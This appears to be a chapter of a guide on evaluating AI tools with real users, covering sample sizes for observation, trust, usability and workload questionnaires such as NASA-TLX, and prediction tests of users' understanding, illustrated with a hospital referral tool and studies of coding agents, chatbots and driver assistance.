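Unlike the Thai nurses, who could see when the tool refused an image, users of an AI agent may have no sign that anything is wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 employees of a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a firm, using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 running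 as an agent. They thought aloud as they worked.

The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute label. The agent tended to go wrong at this step. Suppose it labels people as leavers if they work long hours and rarely meet their manager, then trains a model to predict leavers from their hours and meetings. The model scores above 90% because it has reproduced the agent's own rule, so the score does not show whether it can predict who actually leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage. Ma and colleagues had checked beforehand that the agent made this mistake when given the whole task at once.

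Participants who delegated more tended to get more done but were less able to explain the work afterwards. The researchers rated from the recordings how much of the decision-making each person kept. This rating had a correlation of −0.59 with how complete the work was and +0.73 with how well the person could explain it. Two designers handed in complete notebooks (the documents holding code and results) but scored zero on questions about their contents. One data scientist answered every question correctly but had finished an eighth of the task.

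Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of the models contained label leakage, and none of their creators noticed. Only two participants, both data scientists, spotted leakage or deliberately avoided it.

The researchers identified experts by self-rated skill and experience in data science. Experts more often explored the data first, split the task into parts and challenged the agent's choices. All four participants who gave the agent critical guidance when reviewing its work were experts. Novices more often pasted in the instructions and approved what came back. The researchers could also use the recordings to tell reading from checking, which look much the same in a log. One designer said that she didn't understand the agent's output and couldn't really find faults in it, but she kept reading. Two other novices used AI to check the agent's work, and both finished with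 complete notebooks that contained undetected leakage.

Not every expert took this care. Three of the eight scored zero on understanding. One of them passed the work to several sub-agents, ran out of time before he could review the result, and said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

The paper's summary says that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants who steered the agent by hand scored 62% for validity and those who delegated the building scored 52%, a small gap in a group of this size. Participants who never trained a model also could not commit label leakage. Among those who did train one, four of six experts and seven of nine novices made the mistake, nearly the same rate.

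The trade-off between finishing and understanding is better supported, but the time limit must account for some of it. The company had originally given job applicants several days to do this task without AI. Given an afternoon, the careful experts might have finished too. The agent also wasn't the only reason people missed errors. In a second exercise, 20 participants reviewed a finished analysis without AI, and none of them caught a passage that didn't fit the analysis's own numbers.

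Participants' descriptions of themselves also differed from what the researchers observed. Before the task, participants rated how involved they usually stay when they work with an agent. Seven of the 12 novices claimed more involvement than the researchers then observed, and none claimed less. Some experts claimed more than was observed and others claimed less. The question was about their usual work and the task was unfamiliar, so some of the gap may be because participants adapted to the task. A hospital that asks its nurses how closely they check the tool should still expect the least experienced to overstate it.

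### How many people to watch

Let p be the chance that one user meets a particular problem during a session. The chance that she doesn't is 1 − p. If users are independent of each other, the chance that n of them all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one meets it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that one user meets the problem (p) | Found with 5 users | Found with 15 users | Users needed for a 95% chance |
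|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | 99.6% | 9 |
| 0.10 | 41% | 79% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 14% | 299 |

The first row is the source of the popular rule that five users are enough for a usability test. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) reported that a single user reveals 31% of a design's problems on average, so five reveal about 85%. Nielsen was writing mostly about websites. He recommended testing fifteen users in three rounds of five, with a redesign after each round, and adding users if a product serves distinct groups. Fifteen is also the minimum per user group that the US medical device regulator sets for final testing.

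One weakness of the rule is that its formula uses an average. Suppose half of a tool's problems each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 2%. The average is still 31%, but five users will find 99% of the common problems and about 10% of the rare ones, or roughly 54% overall instead of the predicted 84%. The result also depends on which five users happen to be tested. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and drew random groups of five from them. Some groups had found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of 20 had found 95%.

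The formula also treats all problems alike, which is a more serious weakness when the system is dangerous. Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, reanalysed their own data and found that the formula held for a simple count of problems, but that the results could be highly misleading once they considered each problem's frequency and severity. A team that finds 85% of the problems may find every irritating sound but miss the ignored attachment. If one nurse in a hundred would run into a failure during a session, five nurses have about a 5% chance of revealing it. Longer sessions help, because p grows with the number of letters each nurse handles. The team can also stage a failure it already suspects, but a pilot test of this size will miss most rare failures that nobody suspects.

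Users can also encounter a problem without recognising it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, eleven people encountered the label leakage, which would make p very high, but none of them could have reported it. The researchers found it because they knew the right answer. For silent errors, p in the formula therefore has to be the chance that a user encounters the problem and somebody in the room recognises it.

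### What observers miss

People behave differently when someone is watching. A nurse who is being observed may read letters she would normally skim, so a session that goes well is weaker evidence than one that goes badly. Repeated visits probably help because people get used to the observer. The hospital can also compare the tool's logs from observed and unobserved shifts. If nurses take 50 seconds a letter with an observer present and 20 without, the observed sessions don't show how they normally work. Being watched doesn't always change behavior, though. The expert who didn't verify his code told the researchers he would show them how he usually worked, and he did so on camera.

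Small samples also give no useful rates. If none of five nurses overlooks an attachment, the share of all nurses who would overlook it could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. With 15 nurses, the upper limit is 18%. A finding that three of eight nurses phoned the clinic is a reason to look into the calls, but reporting it as 38% of staff would be a mistake.

Interviews also miss errors that users never noticed, and users' confidence is not a reliable sign that their work is good. In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their output, but it was no better than other participants' output.

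Logs hold traces of workarounds and unplanned extra work, so defenders of these methods slightly overstate their case when they reply that nothing else finds them. For example, the Thai clinics' tool could have recorded a second upload of the same eye. But an analyst would have had to think to look for repeated uploads, and the log would not have shown that the room was too dark or that the patient had no car. Once an observer has seen a nurse retake a photograph, an analyst can count the retakes at every clinic.

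## Questionnaires on trust, workload and ease of use

A hospital can send a questionnaire to all its nurses, while an observer might be able to follow only eight. Nurses can fill it in within a few minutes and report things that no recording shows, such as how hard the work felt. However, their answers may be only weakly related to how they use the tool.

### Why one home-made question is weak

Many teams write a single question of their own, such as "Do you trust the tool?", with answers from 1 to 5. One nurse may think the question is about accuracy, another about patients' privacy, and a third about whether management wants the tool in order to cut jobs. If all three answer 3, the hospital learns almost nothing. Researchers also disagree about what trust means. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) count more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and more than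 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems.

A single answer also depends partly on chance, such as the nurse's mood or the last letter she read. A scale is a set of questions on one topic whose answers the tester combines, so that some of the chance errors cancel out. Its reliability is how consistent its results are, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. One way to measure reliability is to have the same people answer twice within a short time. *Psychometric Concepts*, a guide from the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa), rates 0.60 as acceptable on this test and anything above 0.80 as good. The test is poorly suited to trust, because a nurse who sees the tool miss a stroke between the two rounds ought to change her answer. For trust, researchers more often check internal consistency, which is whether people who score high on one question also tend to score high on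 the others.

If one question has reliability r, then k questions that measure the same thing equally well have a combined reliability of

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.4, five questions reach 0.77 and twelve reach 0.89.

A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Twelve questions about how pleasant the screen looks could be highly reliable and still have nothing to do with trust. Researchers check validity by testing whether scores rise when people use a better system and whether they correlate with measures of related attitudes. These checks require far more people than a typical pilot test has, which is the main reason to use a published scale.

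### Two trust scales

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used trust checklist in 2000. It has 12 statements, which the user rates from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and most of the rest express trust, such as "The system is reliable". The researchers developed the statements by collecting words that people connect with trust and distrust, having others rate the words, and grouping them statistically. The checklist is therefore based on ordinary language, but in the original work they did not test it on people using a real automated system. Some statements also sound odd for some products, such as "The system is deceptive" for an autopilot, though that statement is reasonable for a chatbot.

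To get one score, the tester reverses the five distrust answers (a 2 becomes a 6) and averages all twelve. Scoring trust and distrust separately is often more informative. A nurse on her first day might give 2 to every statement because she has no reason yet to trust the tool or to suspect it. Her single score would be near the middle of the scale, similar to the scores of colleagues who have used the tool for months and have mixed feelings about it.

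The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), published by Wojton and colleagues in 2020, is shorter. Users rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Four concern understanding, such as "I understand the limitations of the system", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently". The tester averages the ratings in each group. The developers found the same two groups of statements in military-affiliated and civilian samples, and the scores correlated with measures of related attitudes. The understanding score reflects users' own opinion of what they understand, so a nurse who is wrong about the tool's limits can still score high.

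### Trust in what, and when?

Even a good scale gives a misleading answer if users have to average over conditions in which the system performs very differently. Razin and Alexander describe the Patriot, an American air defence system that can fire automatically under human supervision. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it hit all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had time to see that these targets weren't missiles and stop the engagement, but they had been trained to trust the system. If someone had asked them the week before how far they trusted Patriot, a high score would have been right for missiles but dangerous for aircraft.

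The hospital should therefore ask separately about typed letters, scanned letters and letters with attachments, and check whether nurses give lower ratings for the types the tool handles less accurately. The US Air Force Test Pilot School asked a similarly specific question when its pilots flew with an AI assistant. According to AFMC, the Air Force's materiel command, a member of the test team said the flights helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what they asked next under pressure.

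Trust also changes with experience, so one questionnaire at the end isn't enough. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 US soldiers at six events for the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Defense Department set up in 2023. In one three-week exercise, soldiers with an armed drone filled in a trust questionnaire before training, after training, after the platoon missions and after the company missions. At a later event, the researchers split soldiers into three groups, and the drone worked better for some groups than for others. That event ended when all three drones had broken. Measuring how much such failures reduced soldiers' trust in the drone requires ratings from both before and after the event.

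The soldiers' survey also shows how hard it is to write good questions. Mezzacappa and colleagues wanted their own survey because the existing scales are based mostly on data from civilians and young service members with little experience in the field. With advice from experts at West Point, they asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. They then used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Three of the four groups made sense: whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust that counted negatively. The researchers concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things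 at once. "The drone is accurate and easy to control" would be such a double question, since a soldier may agree with only half of it.

The factor analysis may also have had too few respondents. The HRI Scale Database's *How the guideline works*, from a George Mason University site that rates scales for human-robot interaction, includes a minimum ratio of 10:1 for the test sample, which normally means ten respondents per question. The analysis used data from 67 soldiers across three events. That is enough for six questions by this rule, and a survey with four groups of questions almost certainly had more.

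Even experienced researchers can write an unclear survey, so a hospital team writing one in an afternoon probably will too. A sensible compromise is to use a published scale unchanged, add two or three questions about the hospital's own concerns, and score the added questions separately.

### Ease of use

The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke wrote in 1986, has ten statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Positive statements ("I thought the system was easy to use") alternate with negative ones ("I found the system unnecessarily complex"). The tester subtracts 1 from each answer to a positive statement, subtracts each answer to a negative statement from 5, adds up the ten results and multiplies the total by 2.5 to get the score.

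Scores on the System Usability Scale run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. Typical products get just under 70, so 55 is poor. Positive and negative statements alternate, which gives some protection against careless answers, because a user who ticks 5 for every statement gets 50 instead of 100. Bangor, Kortum and Miller analysed more than 2,300 completed forms in 2008 and found an internal consistency of 0.91. The scale is therefore a dependable measure of how easy users find a system to use. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that mislabels strokes can still score well if nurses find it easy to use.

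### Workload, scored two ways

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the standard workload questionnaire. During a task or straight after it, users rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Sandra Hart developed it at NASA in the 1980s. According to MeasuringU, a usability research firm, she first asked people in many occupations which words they associate with workload. Then 247 participants across 16 studies rated their experience of various tasks, producing 3,461 data points.

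In the original version, the user also makes 15 choices, one for every possible pair of the six, each time picking the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times she picks an item is its weight. Here is what one nurse might answer after a busy hour with the referral tool:

| Item | Rating | Times picked | Rating × times picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
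| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance (0 = perfect, 100 = failure) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 55 | 2 | 110 |
| Total | 315 | 15 | 1,010 |

The weighted score is 1,010 / 15 = 67.3. The plain mean, which many testers use because it avoids the 15 choices, is 315 / 6 = 52.5. More than half of the gap arises because physical demand, which hardly matters in desk work, has a weight of zero. Both scores are valid, but a hospital that used one for its old procedure and the other for its new tool could report a change of about 15 points when workload had not changed.

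*NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies and found the scale fairly easy to use and reliably sensitive to the differences that experimenters cared about. Studies that compared weighted and unweighted scores disagreed about which is more sensitive, so a pilot team can reasonably skip the 15 pairwise comparisons used to set the weights. It should still keep the six individual ratings. If a tool lowers mental demand by 20 points and raises frustration by 20, the unweighted mean stays the same, and a team that looked only at the mean would miss both changes.

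Hart was assessing her own scale, and others are less satisfied with it. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, review problems with how researchers define and measure mental workload. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, address the problem that different workload measures, including those that don't rely on self-report, often disagree. A rating is good evidence of how loaded a person felt, but it doesn't show how much capacity they had left for an emergency.

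The HRI Scale Database gives these questionnaires low ratings for how thoroughly their developers built and reported them. The Jian checklist scores 46, NASA-TLX 38 and the System Usability Scale 23, while a newer scale for trust in industrial robots scores 85. This way of rating puts older scales at a disadvantage and doesn't account for the decades of use since they were developed. A team that wants to compare its results with other people's still has good reason to choose the familiar scales.

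### The dispute over pilots' ratings

Test pilots have a quicker method, the Bedford scale. The pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions: could I complete the task, was the workload tolerable, and was it satisfactory without reduction? The answers narrow the choice to a small group of descriptions, and the pilot picks a rating from that group. Ratings run from 1 ("workload insignificant") to 10 (task abandoned). The scale copies the design of the older Cooper-Harper scale, which pilots use to rate how well an aircraft handles.

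In its April 2024 guidance on human systems integration, the US Defense Department advises against using either the Bedford or the Cooper-Harper scale to measure workload. There are good statistical grounds for this, because the ratings are ordered but the steps between them aren't equal, so a 3 and a 7 can't be meaningfully averaged to 5. Going from 3 to 4 on the Bedford scale moves the workload from satisfactory to unsatisfactory, while going from 1 to 2 changes very little. Cooper-Harper also combines the aircraft's faults, the result and the pilot's effort in one number, so a tester can't separate them afterwards. *Comparison of Four Subjective Workload Rating Scales* (Hill, Iavecchia and colleagues, 1992) compared a modified Cooper-Harper scale with NASA-TLX and two others. All four were usable, but NASA-TLX was one of the two that did better on sensitivity and operator acceptance.

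Flight testers keep using the ratings anyway, and Brighton and Klaus (2023) list Cooper-Harper alongside NASA-TLX as an accepted industry standard. Joslin, a former test pilot for the US Marine Corps and the Federal Aviation Administration, defends the ratings in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). Before Cooper-Harper, researchers and manufacturers used their own scales, so companies had no consistent way to show the authorities that an aircraft complied with the rules. The scales are also short enough to use in the air. Joslin agrees that the steps are unequal, but doesn't see this as a reason to stop using the scales.

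A test pilot has to decide whether a cockpit needs changing, and a rating of "unsatisfactory" is enough for that. An analyst comparing two cockpits wants averages, but ratings on this scale can't properly be averaged. Testers can accommodate both by reporting counts instead, for example that seven of ten pilots gave a 4 or worse. NASA-TLX is the better choice for nurses, who have never trained on such a scale.

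Joslin also proposes a scale for aircraft with AI, the Pilot Intervention Rating Scale, because existing scales assess a human and a machine together and he knows of none made for AI systems. The tester records whether the pilot had to step in, whether the flight could continue normally, and whether anyone's safety was at risk. An intervention scores from 1, for a routine checklist procedure, to 6, for an emergency procedure that the pilot had to improvise. Someone then has to check whether each intervention was justified, since pilots can also interrupt a system that is working well.

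This scale is useful for logging what the AI got wrong, but it measures neither workload nor trust. It also has no rating for a pilot who fails to step in when needed. At Tempe, the operator's long looks away from the road on the earlier lap would have been recorded as "no pilot action", the best result on the scale.

### Does stated trust predict use?

The US Army's aviator study is useful for looking for a link because Ranes and colleagues used established scales and asked about trust more than once. Before flying, the 17 aviators answered six questions about their general readiness to trust automation. They then filled in the Jian trust checklist after each of four five-minute trials. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two, and the computer logged when each aviator switched it on.

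Aviators who were readier to trust technology in general also gave this automation higher scores. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt. Use varied much more with the task than with questionnaire scores. Aviators turned on the automation unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking a target, but in only about 25 of 68 each for radio messages and monitoring the system. Workload, on the simulator's own sliding scale, averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't.

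Trust may still affect behaviour despite the missing link between them. Each checklist score covered a whole trial, so it couldn't reflect an aviator who trusted the tracking automation but distrusted the radio automation. Switching the automation on was also sensible at either level of reliability, since more automation went with better performance, and people with too much to do may accept help they don't much trust. Finally, if the correlation in a sample of 17 people is zero, the true correlation could still be as high as 0.48.

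Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict use, which seems right for questionnaires about a system as a whole. Home-made questions are even worse predictors, because unreliable measures make real correlations look weaker. The largest correlation a tester can observe is the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a trust question has a reliability of 0.4 and the record of behaviour 0.8, even a perfect correlation would appear as √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.57.

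In the virtual exercise, Mezzacappa and colleagues measured both soldiers' trust in the weapons and their reliance on them. They have so far described their methods, but not whether trust and reliance were correlated.

### Users and experts rate the same chatbots

Questionnaires can also cover the quality of a system's output, and a recent pilot allows a comparison between questionnaire answers and expert opinion. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried out its ARIA evaluation programme on seven AI applications from five organisations. The three scenarios were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal around someone's diet, and planning a trip. Each application went through model testing with scripted prompts, red teaming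 (in which people try to make the application break its rules), and field testing with ordinary use.

Field testers first had a free-play session on a topic of their choice. Then they chatted with the application until they felt they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire, which NIST (2025) prints in full. They rated the information on seven-point scales, such as unhelpful to helpful, inaccurate to accurate, and incomplete to complete. They used four-point scales to say whether the application had broken the scenario's rule, for example by revealing a spoiler, and whether they agreed that "I trust the application" and "I can rely on the application". They also said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, and why. This last question is useful because it brings the user close to a real decision. The two trust questions are the kind of single item that is hard to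 interpret, and NIST left them out of its published scores.

Trained annotators read the conversations and answered questions of their own. NIST converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher score means more risk. These are the field-test results for the three published examples, each a different application:

| Example | Users' score | Annotators' score |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 1.67 | 3.06 |
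| Meal planning | 2.03 | 3.56 |
| Television without spoilers | 5.00 | 3.58 |

For the trip and the meal, users saw less risk than the annotators. This is to be expected, since a person who asks for a recipe may not notice that part of the answer is out of date. For the television example, users saw more risk than the annotators. On the separate questions, they gave the application the best possible score for not revealing spoilers but only middling scores for helpfulness and completeness. Perhaps they saw more risk because the application avoided spoilers by saying too little, a problem that a check for spoilers alone would have missed.

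The gaps between users' and annotators' scores are hard to interpret because the two groups answered different questions. Annotators marked all three applications down heavily for superfluous text, which users were not asked about. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) report 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions in *Branching Out*, so a few people could have moved the users' scores considerably. They warn against ranking the applications, partly because the scores don't yet include a measure of uncertainty. NIST adds that comparing the examples is meaningless because both the application and the task differ.

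Greenberg and colleagues also discuss the meal planner's score of 6.30 in model testing, far worse than the 2.03 from its users. Users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble what people really ask. A pilot team can narrow this down by asking users and experts the same question about the same conversation. The experts may also be wrong. Before NIST calibrated the annotators, they answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether an application had broken its rules, compared with 18% afterwards.

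In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run evaluations of this kind themselves.

### Where questionnaires are worth the trouble

Questionnaires work well for comparing two designs when each user rates both, because differences in how generously people score then cancel out. Suppose 20 nurses try two versions of the referral screen, half of them starting with each, and complete the System Usability Scale after both. If the differences between a nurse's two scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for the average difference is about 7 points (2.09 × 15 / √20, at the 95% level), so an average improvement of 10 points would be larger than the margin of error. The same comparison can't show which of two models is more accurate, because users' impressions can be a poor guide to performance, as they have been when software developers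 judged how much faster AI makes them.

Questionnaires can also show early that users are rejecting a system. A nurse who has gone back to sorting letters by hand produces no decisions for the hospital to analyse, so the questionnaire has to reach people who have stopped using the tool as well as those who still use it. Nurses who report low trust may be mistaken, or they may have noticed a fault that the developers missed. A space to explain the rating will often show which. Nurses will answer more frankly if someone outside their management holds the list that links names to codes.

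Finally, ratings help explain behaviour that the hospital has measured separately. For example, two nurses might both override the tool on a third of the letters where it was right. One has a low TOAST score for performance and a high one for understanding, and writes that the tool missed a heart attack in her first week. The other has the opposite scores and writes that she isn't sure what "urgent" means on the screen. The first nurse needs to see how often the tool is right on letters like the one it missed, and the second needs a clearer label.

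## Testing whether users understand the system and its limits

A nurse who says she understands the tool's limits may be wrong, and a questionnaire won't reveal it. Testers have to ask her questions that have right answers. They can ask her to predict when the tool will fail, or ask her during a task what is going on.

### Predicting the tool's mistakes

The National Academies list prediction tasks among the ways to assess people's mental models of an AI system. For the referral tool, the hospital would show a nurse letters she hasn't seen and ask how likely the tool is to mark each one correctly. The hospital has already run the tool on these letters and had specialists establish the right answers. It should choose letters that any nurse would mark correctly, because otherwise a wrong prediction might only mean she misjudged the patient.

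The hospital also has to decide whether to show the tool's mark. If it hides the mark, the nurse can rely only on her picture of how the tool works. If it shows the mark, she may notice that it looks wrong, which is closer to her real job but also depends on her clinical judgement. Suppose the hospital hides the mark and one nurse gives these answers:

| Letter | Her stated chance that the tool is right | Tool's mark | Squared gap |
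|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Typed, short | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| 2. Typed, short | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| 3. Typed, short | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| 4. Typed, three pages | 0.8 | Right | 0.04 |
| 5. Clean scan | 0.8 | Right | 0.04 |
| 6. Handwritten | 0.4 | Right | 0.36 |
| 7. Handwritten | 0.3 | Wrong | 0.09 |
| 8. Faint scan | 0.4 | Wrong | 0.16 |
| 9. Main finding in an attachment | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.81 |
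| 10. Main finding in an attachment | 0.8 | Wrong | 0.64 |

If a stated chance below 0.5 counts as predicting a failure, she predicted two of the tool's four failures (hits). She also predicted a failure on one of the six letters the tool got right (a false alarm).

These counts don't reflect how sure she was, but the Brier score does. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the tool was right and 0 if it was wrong. Her squared gaps for the ten letters add up to 2.17, so her score is 0.217. A perfect score is 0. Her score is only slightly better than the 0.24 that someone would get by saying 0.6 for every letter, knowing only that the tool got six of the ten right.

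Nobody can expect to improve their Brier score by exaggerating. If a nurse believes that the chance is q but states p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q.

The table shows what she has misunderstood, which the score alone doesn't. She distrusts handwriting and faint scans, but both failures she missed involved attachments. A sentence about attachments would help her more than a general warning that the tool makes mistakes.

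A user can also know how often a system fails without knowing which of its answers are wrong. The first kind of knowledge is calibration and the second is discrimination, a distinction that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws for language models' own confidence. In an ordinary week, when the tool is right on 90% of letters, a nurse who put her confidence at 0.9 for every letter would be perfectly calibrated but would not know which letters to check.

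The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). Testers pair each letter the tool got right with each letter it got wrong, then count the pairs in which the user gave the tool a higher chance of being right on the letter it got right. Ties count as half. This nurse scores 17 out of 24, or 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The hospital has to include more failures in the test than nurses meet at work, because ten ordinary letters would contain only one failure on average. The extra failures make nurses look overconfident. One nurse's average estimate of the chance that the tool was right was 0.71, while the tool was right on 60% of the test letters, but she might be well calibrated in ordinary work. The hospital can tell nurses roughly how many failures to expect, or it can judge only how well they distinguish the letters the tool got right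 from those it got wrong.

Ten letters are also too few to grade one person. A nurse with two hits out of four could have a true hit rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. It is better to give different nurses different letters and combine the results for each type of letter.

### What people think language models know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) reports a prediction test with 301 people. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or short trivia questions, with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants did not see. They calculated that confidence from the probabilities the model assigned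 to possible answers.

With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones:

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This is harder to interpret because the researchers spread the questions evenly over the models' levels of confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot doing better would overestimate it here. This doesn't explain the poor discrimination, because AUC doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong.

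In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". A pilot team that asked users whether they liked the explanations, or felt they understood the model better, might therefore choose long ones that don't help users spot errors.

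When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low, people's judgements were better calibrated and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. However, this was a simulation using answers already collected, so it does not show how people would respond after a month with a chatbot that always words its answers this way.

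Better predictions also didn't lead to better answers. Participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answers, and matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make their answers more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a wrong answer with the right one. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The nurses are in a better position because the tool has only two marks, so a nurse who knows that "routine" is wrong also knows the right answer.

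These experiments used old models. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes could be easier or harder to recognise, so a pilot team can't use this study to estimate the size of the gap.

One likely reason for poor predictions is that people judge language models as they judge each other. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on this by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan. If a friend is fussy about other people's grammar, we expect the friend to write well too. That inference can fail for a language model. A prediction test should therefore include cases that are easy for people but hard for the system, such as a typed letter with an obvious diagnosis in the attachment.

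### Questions about operating limits

A knowledge test asks about whole classes of cases. The testers start with a map of where the system works, which for the referral tool might look like this:

| Type of letter | Letters tested | Tool was right | Correct answer in the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, with all the findings in the letter | 1,500 | 94% | Works well |
| Scanned | 400 | 85% | Works less well |
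| Main finding only in an attachment | 100 | 50% | Works badly |
| Not in English | 0 | Unknown | Untested |

Questions should describe a case instead of asking nurses to recite a rule. One question could be, "A letter mentions tiredness, and the attached blood test shows severe anaemia. How well does the tool handle letters like this?" The test needs cases from every row, including the first, because otherwise a nurse could get full marks by distrusting everything. The answer options should include "untested", because if the tool hasn't been tested on Polish letters, a nurse who says it works badly on them is guessing, even if she turns out to be right.

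Engineers can draw such a map from physics for an aircraft's stall speed, below which the wings no longer produce enough lift. In a level turn, the wings carry more than the aircraft's weight, and the stall speed rises with the square root of the load. An aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in straight flight stalls at about 71 knots in a turn banked at 60 degrees, because the load doubles. Test pilots can confirm a few points, and engineers can plot the rest on a graph in the handbook.

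Machine learning has no such formula. Developers find weak spots by testing, and they can only test conditions someone has thought of. Small differences can matter a great deal. The National Academies mention a Tesla that went 85 mph instead of 35 after testers put a little tape on a road sign. The tool's limits are also hard to see because it gets half of the attachment letters right, and a nurse who has seen three such successes may conclude that it reads attachments. Evidence about any one condition can be limited too. If the tool marked all 50 letters from one clinic correctly, its error rate there could still be around 6%.

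Identifying a system's limits helps users only if someone tells them about those limits. Ford, for example, knew of a limit of its cruise control but left it out of the owner's manual.

A model update can make both the map and the users' knowledge out of date. Suppose a new version of the referral tool raises its accuracy on the same 2,000 letters from 90% to 92%. It might have corrected 60 old mistakes but made 20 new ones, all 20 on scanned letters, where nurses had learned to trust the tool. The hospital should run each new version on a fixed set of letters and compare the marks with the previous version's, letter by letter. It should then tell nurses which rows of the map have changed and test them again on those rows. During the pilot test, it should either block updates or record the version number with every answer.

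Drivers interviewed for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described changing how they drove with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system after software updates. But interviews can't show whether they correctly understood what had changed, and a driver may need to encounter a new fault on the road before adjusting to it.

### What drivers know about partial automation

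Researchers have surveyed drivers' understanding more often than that of any other group of users, and drivers' ratings of their own knowledge are a poor guide to what they know. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,466 US drivers about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and lane centring. Drivers who had bought their car new rated their understanding of both systems higher than those who had bought it used, but the two groups did equally well when tested, and both had only a moderate understanding. The drivers came from an online crowdsourcing platform, so they may not represent drivers in general, but that matters less when comparing two groups from the same platform.

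The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), a nationally representative survey, found that drivers' trust in systems that control both steering and speed rose over the period. In 2025, only about a quarter of drivers were very or extremely concerned about being confused over how to use these systems. The survey asked about attitudes and excluded anyone who said they understood nothing about automation, so it can't show whether knowledge grew along with trust.

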